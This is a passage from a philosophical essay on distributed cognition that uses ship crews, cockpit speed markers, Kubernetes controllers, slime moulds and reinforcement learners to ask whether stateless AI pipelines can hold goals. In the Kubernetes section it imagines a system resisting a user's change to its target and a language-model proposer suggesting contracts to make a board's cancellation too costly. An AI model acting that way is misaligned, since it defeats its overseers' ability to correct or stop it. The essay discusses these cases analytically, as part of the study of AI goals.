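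But everyone on the bridge already had that problem. They all knew that the ship needed a fix, though nobody had planned how to get one. The worry about a pipeline concerns an unintended *end*, such as an east wing that the task statement never mentions. The crew is not an example of that, because it adapted by finding a better way to do what it had been told to do.

### Four claims, and a narrow telephone line

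Blomberg finds four separate claims in Hutchins's approach:

- Ethnography: cognitive science has an inadequate idea of what minds do, and careful descriptions of people at work can improve it.
- Computation: a group with its tools is a computational system, and cognitive science should study it as a unit.
- Extended: cognitive processes can include things outside a person's skin and skull.
- Agency: the whole system can be an agent of some kind, with its own memory, perception and reasoning.

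The fix cycle makes it hard to deny that the crew and its tools perform computation. Even Adams and Aizawa regard Hutchins's theory as an account of "naturally occurring computation", though they deny that the computation is cognition. The claim that it is cognition needs more support. Blomberg thinks the extended claim can't explain why cognitive science, rather than sociology, should study a ship's bridge.

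A crew and its tools could count as one thinking system if there were a way to draw the system's boundary beyond the individual but no wider than the team. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh hold that what belongs to a cognitive process depends on how its elements work together, wherever they are. Hutchins also places the boundaries where the density of interaction falls steeply. Blomberg compares this to the bandwidth criterion, which the philosopher John Haugeland developed from the work of Herbert Simon. By that criterion, things belong to the same component if they exchange a lot of information in ways that are hard to specify, and to different components if they exchange little, through a well-defined interface.

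The telephone circuit is a problem for anyone who applies this criterion to the crew. A bearing to the nearest degree is one of 360 values, which takes fewer than nine bits, so three bearings every three minutes come to about 26 bits. This very narrow and well-defined interface runs through the middle of the supposed system, between the bearing takers and the plotter. The criterion does join a bearing taker to his sight while he lines it up with a landmark. But Hutchins says that the functional system changes as the task changes, so such a unit would last for seconds, much less time than it takes to bring a ship into port.

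A pipeline meets the criterion even less well, because the dense traffic inside a language model ends with each call, and only a few pages of plans and scores may pass between calls. The criterion therefore puts the boundary around the individual call, which retains nothing once it ends.

Clark rejects the criterion. He thinks a person and a tool can form one thinking system despite a real interface between them, provided that practice has fitted them closely together. Blomberg grants that a whole crew might be fitted together in this way, but he questions whether that would matter when the crew as a whole has no experience of its own. He also considers an indirect argument, that extended minds depend so heavily on the team around them that nobody could understand them without studying it. This argument adds nothing if bandwidth is the measure of dependence, because anything coupled tightly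 enough to matter is already part of the extended mind.

The argument that a crew thinks therefore depends on the claim that the crew is an agent. If it were one, it would be natural to call its computations its thinking. But its agency needs at least as much defence as the claim that it thinks.

### Whose goal the crew pursues

Hutchins says that the team as a whole perceives, remembers, detects errors and even shows confirmation bias, and where he takes up the question, he says he means such words literally. Blomberg quotes him and Jim Hollan as saying that, from their perspective, goals "may be properties of institutions, but need not necessarily be properties of individuals".

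A modest reading of this claim is easy to accept. The Navy can want a ship in San Diego by noon even if no sailor aboard cares when it arrives. But that goal belongs to the Navy, and the bridge team is part of how the Navy pursues it. In the factory example, the company plays the Navy's role, and nobody doubts that it has a goal. On a stronger reading, the bridge team has a goal of its own, separate from the Navy's, but nothing in the fix cycle requires that.

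Using distributed cognition to show that a system has a goal can also be circular. The researchers Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, whom Blomberg cites, suggest that distributed cognition suits highly structured systems to which one can attribute an overall goal. Without such a goal, it is difficult to describe what the system does as solving a problem. If they are right, a successful description can't be evidence that the system has the goal, because the researcher had to attribute the goal to the system to write the description. This does no harm on a warship, because the crew has orders that anyone can check. But describing the factory pipeline as solving the problem of how to finish the east wing would assume that the pipeline has a goal, which is what is in dispute.

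Everyday speech doesn't help much either in deciding whether a group has goals of its own. Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, points out that English speakers are comfortable saying "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system", even though the sentence may not be literally true. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, treats the matter as one for the philosophy of science and asks what evidence would support the claim that a group has mental states beyond those of its members.

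According to Blomberg, Rupert sets a minimum condition for a group mind, which is that the group's representations must be mental, not just conventional symbols that sometimes produce mental representations in the members' heads. Rupert argues that the symbols passing through a group fail this condition on several well-known theories. The digits in a bearing log mean a direction because sailors use them that way, so the objection is close to the one Adams and Aizawa made about Otto's notebook. Rupert's 2011 survey also discusses an appeal to Occam's razor. If what each sailor thinks and says explains how the ship got its fix, there is nothing left for a group mind to explain.

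In reply, *Recognizing group cognition* argues that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how they are organized and go beyond an aggregate of what their members can do. On this view, anyone who rules this out in advance has to explain why cognition should occur at only one level of organization. Hutchins's work offers some support. He studied how patterns of communication affect a group by simulating communities of simple neural networks, and found to his surprise that more communication was not always better. So a group's performance can depend on who talks to whom as well as on how good each member is.

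This seems right about capacities, but a capacity is not a goal. The same crew, organized in the same way, can take a ship into harbour in the morning and, given a different order, take it out again in the afternoon.

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts distributed cognition but rejects distributed knowledge and agency. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he holds that only the navigator, and perhaps his assistant, knows the result of the team's work. In Blomberg's account, Giere regards "cognition" as a technical term that specialists may define as they please, so a system can count as cognitive simply because it produces knowledge. But he objects to applying the everyday words "believe" and "remember" to a crew and its equipment. He also regards the people in such a system as its only source of agency.

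Krist Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that Giere's version of distributed cognition still has all the marks of individual cognition. Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific cognition can centre on human beings without being confined to them. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, think that some of Giere's critics misread him. They also reconsider his reluctance to apply mental terms to whole systems, and present two recent attempts to say when applying them is reasonable.

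Giere's position raises few difficulties for a ship, because somebody aboard or ashore can always have the goal. A pipeline, however, may run all night with nobody watching. On Giere's view, its goal then belongs to the operators or to no one. This answer is clear, but it assumes that only people are agents, which is much easier to accept for telescopes and bearing logs than for a component that can discuss its plan in English.

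Graham Button also criticises Hutchins's approach, though he is concerned less with minds than with explanation. His *Book Review* (1997) of *Cognition in the Wild* praises the descriptions of navigation but says that the account of the work would be no less convincing without the cognitive vocabulary. Talk of goals can be removed in the same way. "The team wanted to reach port" can become "the captain had ordered them to bring the ship in" without any loss to the story of the voyage, because there was an order and the crew was following it. If a pipeline carried on with a wing after the operators had cancelled it, there would be no order to cite in place of a goal.

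### A representation that belongs to nobody

Blomberg doesn't decide whether crews can be agents, but he tentatively proposes one way the idea could make sense. A number in the bearing log means something to the sailor who reads it, and it also plays a role in the system that computes the ship's position. If a system contained some representations that played such a role but meant nothing to any member, an explanation in terms of what the members think would probably be inadequate, and treating the whole system as a kind of agent might have some benefit.

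It is hard to find a clear example on the bridge of a representation that no crew member understands. The digits 045 may mean little to the bearing taker, but he reads them as digits, and the plotter understands them as a direction. The new division of labour after the gyrocompass failed went unnoticed for a time, but it was a pattern in the work and didn't stand for anything, so it wasn't a representation.

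The proposal's result for a pipeline depends on whether one thinks language models understand what they read. If they understand nothing, then no file in the pipeline is a representation for any component, and the condition is far too easy to meet, since an ordinary payroll program would also meet it. If they do understand, the task statement fails the condition, because the proposer understands it.

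A less obvious candidate could still pass, such as a table of plan-scoring weights that together represented the goal of finishing the east wing, even though no component interpreted them that way. The half-built wing could not pass, because it doesn't represent anything. So Blomberg's proposal gives no reason to call a pipeline an agent based on state-driven persistence alone.

### Changing the whole crew at once

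The pipeline's chain of small steps is quite similar to the ship's. No component of the factory pipeline needs an overview of the project, just as a bearing taker doesn't need one of the voyage. Hutchins thought one advantage of studying a crew was that a researcher can stand inside the system and watch symbols move from one medium to the next. An engineer can follow information through a pipeline's files in the same way, but can less easily observe what happens inside each model.

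The comparison between a navigation team and a stateless pipeline doesn't extend to memory. Keller and Bazerman describe experienced navigators who know the charts so well that they can feel when the readings contain an error. A plotter also remembers the last fix and would be suspicious of a new one that had the ship crossing a peninsula. A stateless evaluator could make the same check only if the control program included the last fix in the evaluator's context.

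Crews resemble pipelines in that they outlast their members, but a crew's membership changes gradually. Seifert and Hutchins say that a working team has to produce its result and reproduce itself at the same time, as experienced people leave and novices arrive. People leave a few at a time, and newcomers learn the job alongside sailors who remember last month. In a pipeline without memory, every agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones.

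The Navy gave the crew its task. In the *Review Symposium*, Hutchins explains how a social hierarchy can distribute attention across the parts of a complicated goal. The captain thinks about the harbour, the plotter about the next fix, and the bearing taker about the lighthouse. He also says that sailors consent to let others constrain their behaviour, and in his own introduction he grants that the people in the system can't be described entirely in computational terms. They can refuse an order, or ask what it is for. Somebody has a goal at every level, so there is no need to posit a separate goal for the whole crew. A pipeline also has a hierarchy of tasks, but it is far less certain that any component has its task as a goal, as the plotter does.

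If the Navy replaced the entire bridge crew after every fix, as the agency replaces the hotel's clerks, each new crew could still take the next fix. But if nobody had written down the destination, they would have to work out where the ship was going from the line of fixes on the chart. They might see that the line ran straight towards a harbour mouth and guess correctly that the last crew meant to enter. However, the line only records where the ship has been, and the new crew would still need a reason to continue on that course.

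## Stored targets: an airliner's speed markers and a server cluster's controllers

A written destination would let each new bridge crew continue the last one's course. Airline pilots and the software that manages server clusters both work from stored targets like this. In each case, a number stored outside the pilots or programs that act on it specifies the desired state, and it remains there when the pilots attend to something else or the programs stop running.

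### Finding the speeds

Below a certain speed, an airliner's wing no longer produces enough lift and the aircraft stalls, which is very dangerous near the ground. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats and flaps, devices on the edges of the wing that change its shape and area. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed. The crew also needs a landing speed, which pilots call the reference speed. It must be slow enough for the length of the runway but fast enough to keep control and to climb away if the landing fails. All these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

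Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), describes how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, finds its approach and landing speeds. He was a qualified commercial pilot and had watched more than 100 flights from the cockpit. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet of printed cards to the page for 122,000. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. For landing with the flaps at 40 degrees, it gives a reference speed of 128. The crew doesn't have to calculate anything, because each card lists the speeds for its weight. In many older cockpits, the pilots look the speeds up in a table and write them on a plastic card with a grease pencil.

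The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of his own airspeed dial. A fifth marker, the "salmon bug", sits inside the dial and shows the speed set for the automatic systems, including the autothrottle, which controls engine power.

As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first marker, and the flying pilot calls for the slats as it gets close. He only has to see that the needle is near the marker, instead of remembering 227, reading the current speed from the scale and comparing the two. The salmon bug makes another comparison easier because its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. The engineers hadn't anticipated this use. They had made the base that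 wide so that pilots could find it easily without its covering more than one of the scale's large tick marks.

Hutchins argues that speed bugs give pilots a different, easier task rather than improving their memory, and that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering. He uses "memory" to mean creating a representation inside the system, saving it and using it to organize later activity. By that definition, the cockpit has a memory and so does any pipeline with a task file, though a system can remember a number without having any goal that involves it. The pilots still have to know which bug goes with which flap setting, because the dial doesn't label them. A language model's weights would have to supply the same sort of knowledge for the model to use a file.

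### Two ways for a marker to mismatch

Suppose the pilot has mistakenly set the landing marker to 138 when the card gives 128. He corrects the mistake by moving the marker. Now suppose the marker is correctly at 128 but the needle is at 138 just before touchdown. He leaves the marker alone and slows the aircraft.

By Anscombe's test, the marker is a record of the speed looked up for the plane's weight when the pilot compares it with the card, and a directive for flying when he compares it with the needle. A task file can work the same way. "Finish by June" may record what a company's board decided in January and also be the deadline the evaluator scores plans against. If the file has July by mistake, the operators should correct the file, but if the building is late, they should speed up construction.

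Before using the markers as directives, the crew checks that they record the right speeds. A checklist on the final approach has each pilot compare their markers with the other's and with the card. This catches a marker set incorrectly, but it won't reveal that somebody chose the wrong card, because all the markers will match that card. To catch that mistake, a pilot has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight display, which on the MD-80 is a few inches above the card.

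### When pilots get the wrong target

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated two flights on which the target speed was too low because the crew had entered a wrong weight. According to the ATSB's *Stickshaker activation* (2012), the crew of a Boeing 717 bound for Kalgoorlie in 2010 typed the wrong figure from the load sheet into the flight computer before take-off. The computer then calculated the landing speed for an aircraft 9,415 kilograms lighter than theirs, and the crew approached the airport with a target of 121 knots.

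The autothrottle adjusted thrust to reach that target. The copilot, who was flying, "didn't like the speed" it was commanding and kept holding the throttles higher. During the turn towards the runway, the control column shook to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall, and the crew soon abandoned the approach. They added five knots and tried again, but the column shook a second time. On the third attempt, the captain flew at about 130 knots and landed.

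The crew had rejected the target without finding out what was wrong with it. Both pilots thought turbulence was making the aircraft hard to handle. Unlike the autothrottle, they had an idea of what the target was for, so they could tell from the aircraft's behaviour that the target wasn't serving that purpose.

The ATSB's *Data input error involving a Boeing 737, VH-XZI* (2015) reports that the first officer of a Boeing 737 approaching Adelaide in 2014 entered a landing weight of 52 tonnes when he meant 62. Stall speed rises roughly with the square root of weight, so the resulting reference speed would be about √(52/62), or 0.92, of the correct one. If the correct speed were 140 knots, the computer would give about 128.

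The first officer noticed that the speed marker was unusually close to an amber band on the display, which the computer had drawn using the correct weight. When he went back to the page where he had typed 52, the page had reverted to the correct weight and a higher landing speed. The target in use had not changed, because the computer doesn't update a reference speed once a pilot has selected it. He told the captain that the speed was "wrong". The captain didn't hear him clearly, assumed he was talking about a new company procedure, and continued the landing. When the captain pushed the throttles forward to allow for the wind, the first officer thought he was responding to the warning. The aircraft landed with its nose about twice as high as normal, but no one was injured and the aircraft wasn't damaged.

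So pilots can reject a bad target, but they don't always do so in time, and they need evidence from somewhere other than the target, such as the amber band at Adelaide. Hutchins points out that a speed bug is much less likely to lose its value than a pilot is to forget it, and this is just as true when the value is wrong.

### Three copies of a program

Kubernetes, open-source software that Google developed, runs programs across a cluster, a group of servers that work together. A user who wants three copies of a web program stores an object instead of starting each copy herself. The object's "spec" holds the desired state, and the system adds a "status", which holds the current state. The Kubernetes documentation calls such an object a "record of intent", but by Anscombe's test the spec is a directive and only the status is a record.

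Small programs called controllers compare the desired state with the current one and act on the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns equipment on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature somebody has set.

For copies of a program, the rule is simple. Let *r* be the number of copies wanted and *n* the number the controller counts. If *r* − *n* is positive, the controller creates that many copies. If it is negative, the controller deletes the surplus. Suppose a server breaks down, taking one of three copies with it, and the controller crashes before it can react:

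| Event | Wanted (*r*) | Counted (*n*) | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user stores a target of three | 3 | 0 | Creates three copies |
| A server fails, then the controller crashes | 3 | – | Nothing |
| A new controller starts | 3 | 2 | Creates one copy |
| The user edits the target to two | 2 | 3 | Deletes one copy |

If the program had crashed while its server kept working, the controller would usually have had nothing to do because, according to Kubernetes, an agent on the server restarts the program in place.

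The new controller has no record of what happened before it started, and it doesn't need one. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* explains that these loops act on what they observe, so a controller that fails or restarts "simply picks up where it left off". The new controller reads a target of three, counts two copies, and starts a third. It would have done the same if nothing had failed and the user had just raised the target from two to three. As in the factory pipeline, different histories that lead to the same state lead to the same next step.

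The controller also gives its own earlier work no special protection. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the documentation page for the object that keeps a set number of copies running, gives the order in which a controller deletes surplus copies. It first deletes any still waiting for a server. It then considers a deletion cost that users can assign, how many copies share each server, and finally age, with newer copies going first. If the copies differ only in age, it may delete the replacement it has just made.

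### What the controller counts

A controller identifies its copies by their labels, short tags that users attach. In one example in the documentation, a user starts two greeting programs labelled "frontend" and then asks for three copies of a different program with the same label. The controller adopts the two greeting programs, creates one copy of the requested program, and stops. The target is met because three programs have the label, although two of them are the wrong program.

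Something similar can happen with a new version of a program. The spec includes a template for the copies, but the controller uses it only when it creates a copy. If a user replaces the object with another that has the same label and a new template, the controller leaves the existing copies unchanged. The cluster could keep running three copies of last year's version under a spec that describes this year's. Finding out what goal such a system works toward requires looking at what it compares as well as at its directive. In the factory pipeline, that would mean looking at how the evaluator scores plans.

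A pilot who kept the needle on the marker and paid attention to nothing else would be in a similar position to the controller. The autothrottle at Kalgoorlie came close to this. But the 717 also had a copilot who could see that keeping the needle on the marker no longer kept the aircraft safe, and nothing in the replica controller can detect when three copies with the right label are no longer enough.

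This also means that the cluster accepts bad targets as readily as good ones. A user who types 30 instead of 3 will get thirty copies, if the servers have room for them. Her mistake is much like the first officer's 52 for 62, but no part of the controller can detect the error.

### Restoring a target without guarding it

In a thin sense, the cluster has the goal of keeping three copies running. It restores that number after many kinds of disturbance, even when a new controller takes over. This requires both the stored number and a controller, so the goal in this sense belongs to the two together. On the ship, people had goals at every level, but no part of the cluster wants three copies. The documentation describes the desired state as what the *user* wants.

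The thin goal still helps predict what the controller will do. An operator cannot reduce the number of copies by deleting one, because the controller replaces copies that are "deleted or terminated for any reason". If she lowers the target instead, the controller removes the surplus copies.

A system would need to do more than this to guard its goal. Suppose a different system predicted how many copies would be running next week and preferred actions that brought the number close to three. If it predicted that a user was about to change the target to two, it would count the change as a loss, since that would move the number further from three, and it would prefer actions that stopped her. The Kubernetes controller makes no such prediction and uses only the current target in its subtraction.

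Lack of access only partly explains this, because controllers can write to the objects that configure them. The controller for one-off tasks, for example, marks a task as finished. A programmer could write a controller that changed every two back to a three, but she would have to add that behaviour deliberately, because storing a target and restoring it after failures doesn't produce it.

An operator might still see something that looks like guarding. Kubernetes has an autoscaler, which changes the desired number of copies as demand rises and falls. In the documentation's example, its minimum is three. If an operator edited the target to two while this autoscaler was running, it would raise the number to three again. But the autoscaler is following its own directive, and it stops undoing the edit once somebody lowers its minimum to two. Resistance to an edit may therefore mean only that there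 is a second directive somewhere else. Until operators found that directive, their edits would have no lasting effect.

The cluster thus counts against one argument for worrying about pipelines, that a system which keeps returning to its target will also protect it. But it doesn't support the claim that a pipeline without memory can't protect its target. The controller is easy to redirect because it only subtracts, and a language model can do much more in a single call. Suppose the proposer's task is to finish the factory by June, and the site description mentions that the board will meet in April to consider cancelling the project. The proposer could suggest signing contracts in March that would make cancellation too expensive. It wouldn't need to remember earlier mornings, because the deadline and the meeting would both be in its context.

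## Trails as memory: slime mould and reinforcement learners

A slime mould leaves a trail just by moving, unlike pilots, who set their speed markers deliberately, or a Kubernetes user, who types in the number of copies she wants. The trail helps the slime mould find its way. Some biologists and philosophers regard it as a memory outside the organism, and machine-learning researchers have since formalised the idea. If they are right, a system can remember through its surroundings even when nobody has set up a file or a dial for the purpose. This may not mean that a system's goal could be in its surroundings in the same way.

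### A slime mould in a trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain. Its parts pulse faster where it senses food, and its fluid flows that way. As it crawls, it leaves a thick mat of clear, non-living slime. In the wild, this slime mostly covers areas where the organism has already foraged and little food remains, according to Aeon's *What can slime mould teach us about biological memory*.

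In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) first gave slime moulds a choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze. Both arms led to the same food, but one had slime on it. Of 40 slime moulds, 39 took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, they still went for the food and showed no preference between the arms. The slime came from a culture that had crawled over the surface, so a slime mould seems to avoid marked ground whether or not it made the marks.

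The researchers then put glucose behind a U-shaped barrier of dry plastic, which slime moulds can't cross. The glucose spread through the jelly underneath and drew each slime mould into the U, where following the glucose more closely would only keep it there. Half of the 48 slime moulds started on clean jelly. The other half started on jelly already coated with slime, so their own trails didn't change the surface. Within 120 hours, 23 of the 24 on clean jelly reached the glucose, but only 8 of the 24 on coated jelly did. Those on coated jelly moved just as fast but spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already crossed.

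The coating might have made the glucose harder to sense, so Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment without the barrier. The coating then made no detectable difference, and only one slime mould in each group failed to reach the glucose. So the trail helps a slime mould get out of a trap but doesn't draw it to the glucose.

However, a slime mould also has internal state. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime mould cognition, describes how the tubes near a food source thicken while more distant ones shrink, which may store the food's location inside the organism.

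### Whether the trail is memory

Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, argue that the slime mould's trail is external memory and that using it is extended cognition. They hold that an organism can be capable of cognition without a nervous system or anything that does the job of a brain. They also suggest that such trails may have evolved before internal spatial memory. Their position goes further than the argument from Otto, which compares his notebook with what Inga's brain does for her.

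The slime mould could not meet the conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's case, since it has never consciously endorsed anything. But human memory may not meet them either. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues from research on forgetting, and on how people monitor their own memories, that biological memory fails most of those conditions. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, summarize the requirements that Sims and Kiverstein use instead:

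- **Value:** the memory improves decisions enough to be worth its cost over the long run.
- **Change:** the memory can alter.
- **Selection:** some process determines whether the memory is relevant at the moment.

The trap experiment supports the first condition. Every crawl adds slime, which meets the second. The third is harder to judge because a slime mould ignores slime when both arms of the maze have it, which could be a simple form of selection or the result of two equal repulsions cancelling out.

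None of these conditions requires the goal to be in the trail. The first even presupposes a goal, because we can't judge whether the trail's benefits outweigh its drawbacks without already knowing that finding food is good for a slime mould.

### A cart with one bit of memory

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes its situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually becomes more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. The simplest such programs choose each action from the current observation alone, so once training ends, they have no more memory than a stateless component.

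In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave programs of this kind an external store of bits. The program observes the bits along with everything else, and its actions include setting a bit to 1 or clearing it to 0. They compare this to tying a string around a finger, or leaving a book by the door to remember to take it to work. They call the approach stigmergic, after the biological term for the way insects' work prompts further work.

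In one of their tasks, a cart drives along a row of five locations from an unloading point to a loading point and back. It can't observe whether it is loaded, so a location in the middle looks the same on the way out as on the way home. A fixed rule for that location would always send the cart in the same direction. With one bit, the cart can follow a better rule:

1. At the unloading point, set the bit to 1.
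2. While the bit is 1, drive right.
3. At the loading point, clear the bit to 0.
4. While the bit is 0, drive left.

The cart learned this rule without anyone programming it in. Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning algorithms 50 times each, and most runs settled on the shortest trip, which took nine steps. In a harder version with a second loading point and a punishment for picking up a load, only one of the algorithms consistently came close to the best route. The other penalised every action in a bad trip equally, including the good ones.

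The bit is partly a record that the cart is empty and partly an instruction to drive right. Suppose a fault flips it from 0 to 1 while the cart is bringing a load home. The cart turns around, drives back to the loading point, clears the bit there and then delivers the load late. The bit temporarily determined where the cart was heading, so we can reasonably say it stored a temporary destination. But the fault didn't change what the cart had learned to achieve. The cart treats 1 as "drive right" only because that earned rewards in training, and a cart that had learned to use 1 for left and 0 for right would perform equally well.

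Later researchers found that programs often struggle to learn to use such a store. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Valenzano and colleagues, 2020) reports that two standard algorithms could not consistently learn to use one bit of memory in a small task where the program had to remember whether gravity was on. One difficulty is that the program can write anything to the bit, whatever has happened, whereas a slime mould can leave slime only where it has been. In the factory, the building is more like the trail, and a progress file is like the bit, since a model could mark the roof as finished when there is no roof.

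### What a folded page guarantees

Martin and colleagues set out to describe memory in surroundings that have no special store. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. If *o* is an artifact of *o′*, then whenever the agent observes *o*, it must have observed *o′* at some earlier time. In symbols, where *t′* is earlier than *t*:

P(observed *o′* at *t′* | observes *o* at *t*) = 1

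In their example, Alice reads a few pages of a book at a time and folds the corner of the page where she stops. When she later finds a folded page, she can be certain that she has seen it unfolded. The fold doesn't show whether she wants to finish the book.

Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns how much of the past an agent needs to keep. Let *H* be a history of observations and actions that includes an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. Call that earlier observation *D*, and let *H′* be the same history without it. Let *X* be whatever the agent observes next. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the theorem,

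I(*X*; *H*) = I(*X*; *H′*)

so the shorter history is just as good for predicting what comes next. The proof takes two steps. Because *H* is *H′* with *D* added, a standard rule splits the information into two parts:

I(*X*; *H*) = I(*X*; *H′*) + I(*X*; *D* | *H′*)

The last term is what *D* adds once *H′* is known. It is zero because *H′* still contains the artifact, which determines what *D* was. If a history of ten observations contains three artifacts of three different earlier observations, seven observations are enough.

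The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which requires certainty. If Alice's brother also folds pages, a fold no longer guarantees that she has seen the page before. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will consider this a limitation, and they leave partial information for future work. The theorem also doesn't cover goals, because it concerns only how well the past predicts the next observation.

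To test whether an agent relies on its surroundings in this way, the researchers compare performance with and without artifacts. Suppose an agent with capacity *C*, the number of adjustable weights it has for learning, achieves performance *P* in surroundings with artifacts. The researchers imagine an "artifactless copy" of those surroundings, identical except that added noise breaks the guarantees. The agent *externalizes memory* if every agent of the same design with capacity *C* or less does worse than *P* in the copy. If an agent there needs a larger capacity *C′* to reach *P*, the difference *C′* − *C* is an upper limit on how much memory the first agent externalized.

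In a talk named after the paper, *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin (2026) added the requirement that some larger agent in the copy must do no better than the first agent. He justified the test by arguing that achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which must come from the agent or its environment. If an agent achieves the goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have provided the rest.

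A defender of the embedded view could reject the first premise and say that a visible trail only makes the task easier, so less memory is needed. The test would give the same result on either view, so it can't show which is right.

### Sixteen weights and a visible path

Martin and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated grid of 13 by 13 cells. The agent always starts from the same cell, moves one cell at a time, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching an unmarked goal cell. Each cell has its own faint pattern of 8 by 8 black and white pixels. The full view covers the agent's cell and the eight around it, or 24 by 24 pixels.

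The simpler of their two kinds of agent scores each possible move by multiplying every pixel it sees by a weight and adding up the results. With 576 weights per move, it sees the full view, but with 16 it sees only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting weights, known as seeds. Each arrival earned one point, so these average totals count arrivals at the goal:

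| Path in view | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Path made by the agent | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per move reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights per move and no path. By the researchers' measure, the smaller agent had externalized at most 48 weights per move. It didn't need to tell all 169 cells apart, because a few horizontal and vertical pixels showed the path's direction.

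In this comparison, an agent with fewer weights also sees less, so the results mix the effects of a small memory with those of a narrow view. The second kind of agent, a neural network, always had the full view. The shortest path also helped the network, but less. A network with three layers of 16 units averaged 4,313 arrivals with the path and 3,658 without it.

The empty grid is also not quite an artifactless copy. Every attempt begins in the same cell, so if the agent sees any other view, it must have already seen the starting view, which fits the definition of an artifact. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much a visible path helps than of the theorem.

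The misleading path headed towards the goal and then veered away, so agents that only followed it would have gone wrong. At every capacity, the simpler agents still did better with this path than with no path. They met the researchers' test for externalized memory in two cases, and the neural networks met it in none. With 576 weights, the simpler agents did about as well with the misleading path as with the shortest one. They had apparently learned to use it as a landmark. Geometric shapes scattered across the grid also helped, although they didn't lead anywhere.

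The path made by the agent is the closest to a slime trail. Pixels appear where the agent has moved, then gradually fade. Early in training, the agent wanders and so does its path, but as the agent improves, the path becomes a good route to the goal. The reward did not encourage the agent to leave a path or to follow one.

This path passed the test at only one capacity. An agent with 256 weights and its own path averaged 7,599 arrivals, compared with 6,434 for an agent with 400 weights and no path. That result depends partly on an odd baseline, since agents without a path did worse with 400 weights than with 256, where they averaged 6,842. Compared with the 256-weight baseline, the self-made path's advantage is only about 1.4 standard errors, too small to meet the researchers' 5% significance threshold. In his talk, Martin says more cautiously that this path "approximately" satisfies the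 definition in a few cases.

Martin and colleagues argue that their paths meet the three conditions for external memory. The fixed paths fit the second condition poorly because they never change. The researchers infer that reading may matter more than writing when an agent learns to navigate, and that the conditions may need refining. But they drew the fixed paths in advance, so those paths contain nothing about what the agent did before and are more like road signs than memories. The self-made path is better evidence for memory that an agent leaves in its surroundings, although its results are weaker.

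### From external memory to an external goal

Even if all these trails are memories, a system that remembers through its surroundings doesn't necessarily have its goal there too. The trails depend on what the agent has done, but its goal comes from somewhere else.

The slime mould's goal comes from the way the organism responds to glucose. Reid and colleagues call the well of glucose "the goal", and slime moulds were still drawn to it when their trails were useless. The cart was trained with rewards for delivering loads, and the grid agents with rewards for reaching one particular cell, which built those preferences into their programs. Martin and colleagues point out that their paths have no direction. The pixels can guide an agent between the start and the goal in either direction, so an agent rewarded for reaching the other end could use the same path.

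The grid agent with 16 weights is a harder case, because it may have learned little more than to follow the path. If someone stopped its training and redrew the path to a different corner, the agent might well go there. The path would then determine its destination much as the stored number three determines how many copies a cluster runs, and there would be a good case for saying that the path had become a directive for that agent. Martin and colleagues didn't try this. The evidence would be the agent's response to the new path. The test for externalized memory wouldn't show it, since an agent that used the path only as a landmark could also pass. If training continued instead, the agent would gradually learn to stop going to the new corner, because it would get no reward there.

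The factory's half-built east wing can serve as memory much as a trail does. Its walls show that somebody laid foundations there, so the pipeline may not need a log of it. No component remembers seeing the bare foundations, so only the pipeline as a whole could count as the agent whose past the walls preserve. But the walls don't determine what should happen next. An evaluator that scores plans by how soon the factory opens might favour finishing the wing, while one that scores them by how much steel the company can resell might favour taking it down.

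## Language-model agents that keep their goals in text

Unlike the walls of an unfinished wing, a sentence in a file can specify what to do next. Many language-model agents store such sentences, and some philosophers regard them as the agent's beliefs and desires. If these philosophers are right, a system could have a goal even if its model retains nothing, and anyone who opened the file could read that goal.

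### How a program supplies the memory

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, runs tools, tracks the state and starts the next round.

A well-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant begins with a short text that gives an occupation, some relationships and some goals. A typical day then runs as follows:

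1. The program writes down what the inhabitant observes, in ordinary sentences, in a file called the memory stream.
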